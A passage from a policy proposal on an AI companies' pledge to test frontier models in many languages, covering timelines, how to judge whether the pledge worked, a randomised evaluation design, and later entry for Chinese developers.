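| End of December 2027 | Companies | The rule in each company's safety framework, and results for every frontier model released since October |
| 2028 summit | An outside tracker and the institutes | A list of who complied, and fresh tests of the released models |

The best evidence that the promise had worked would be a record showing that testers found a failure in Swahili, the company fixed it, and the same attack no longer worked on the released model. If the Kenyan team had written the questions that exposed the failure, it would also be clear what wider participation had added.

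The organisers could also estimate the effect of the promise itself. They could list 20 languages and randomly choose ten in which companies must test their models in the first year. The institutes would test the models in all 20 languages before and after that year. If acceptable answers rose from 70 to 82 per cent in the chosen languages and from 70 to 76 per cent in the others, the estimated effect would be 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points. Fixes may carry over to the other languages, in which case the true effect would be larger. The requirement could extend to the other ten languages in the second year.

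Chinese developers may not sign in June. The other companies needn't wait for them, but the text should let Chinese developers join later on the same terms, as China did with the nuclear pledge. In the meantime, the institutes can run the same tests on Chinese open-weight models after release and publish the scores beside everyone else's.
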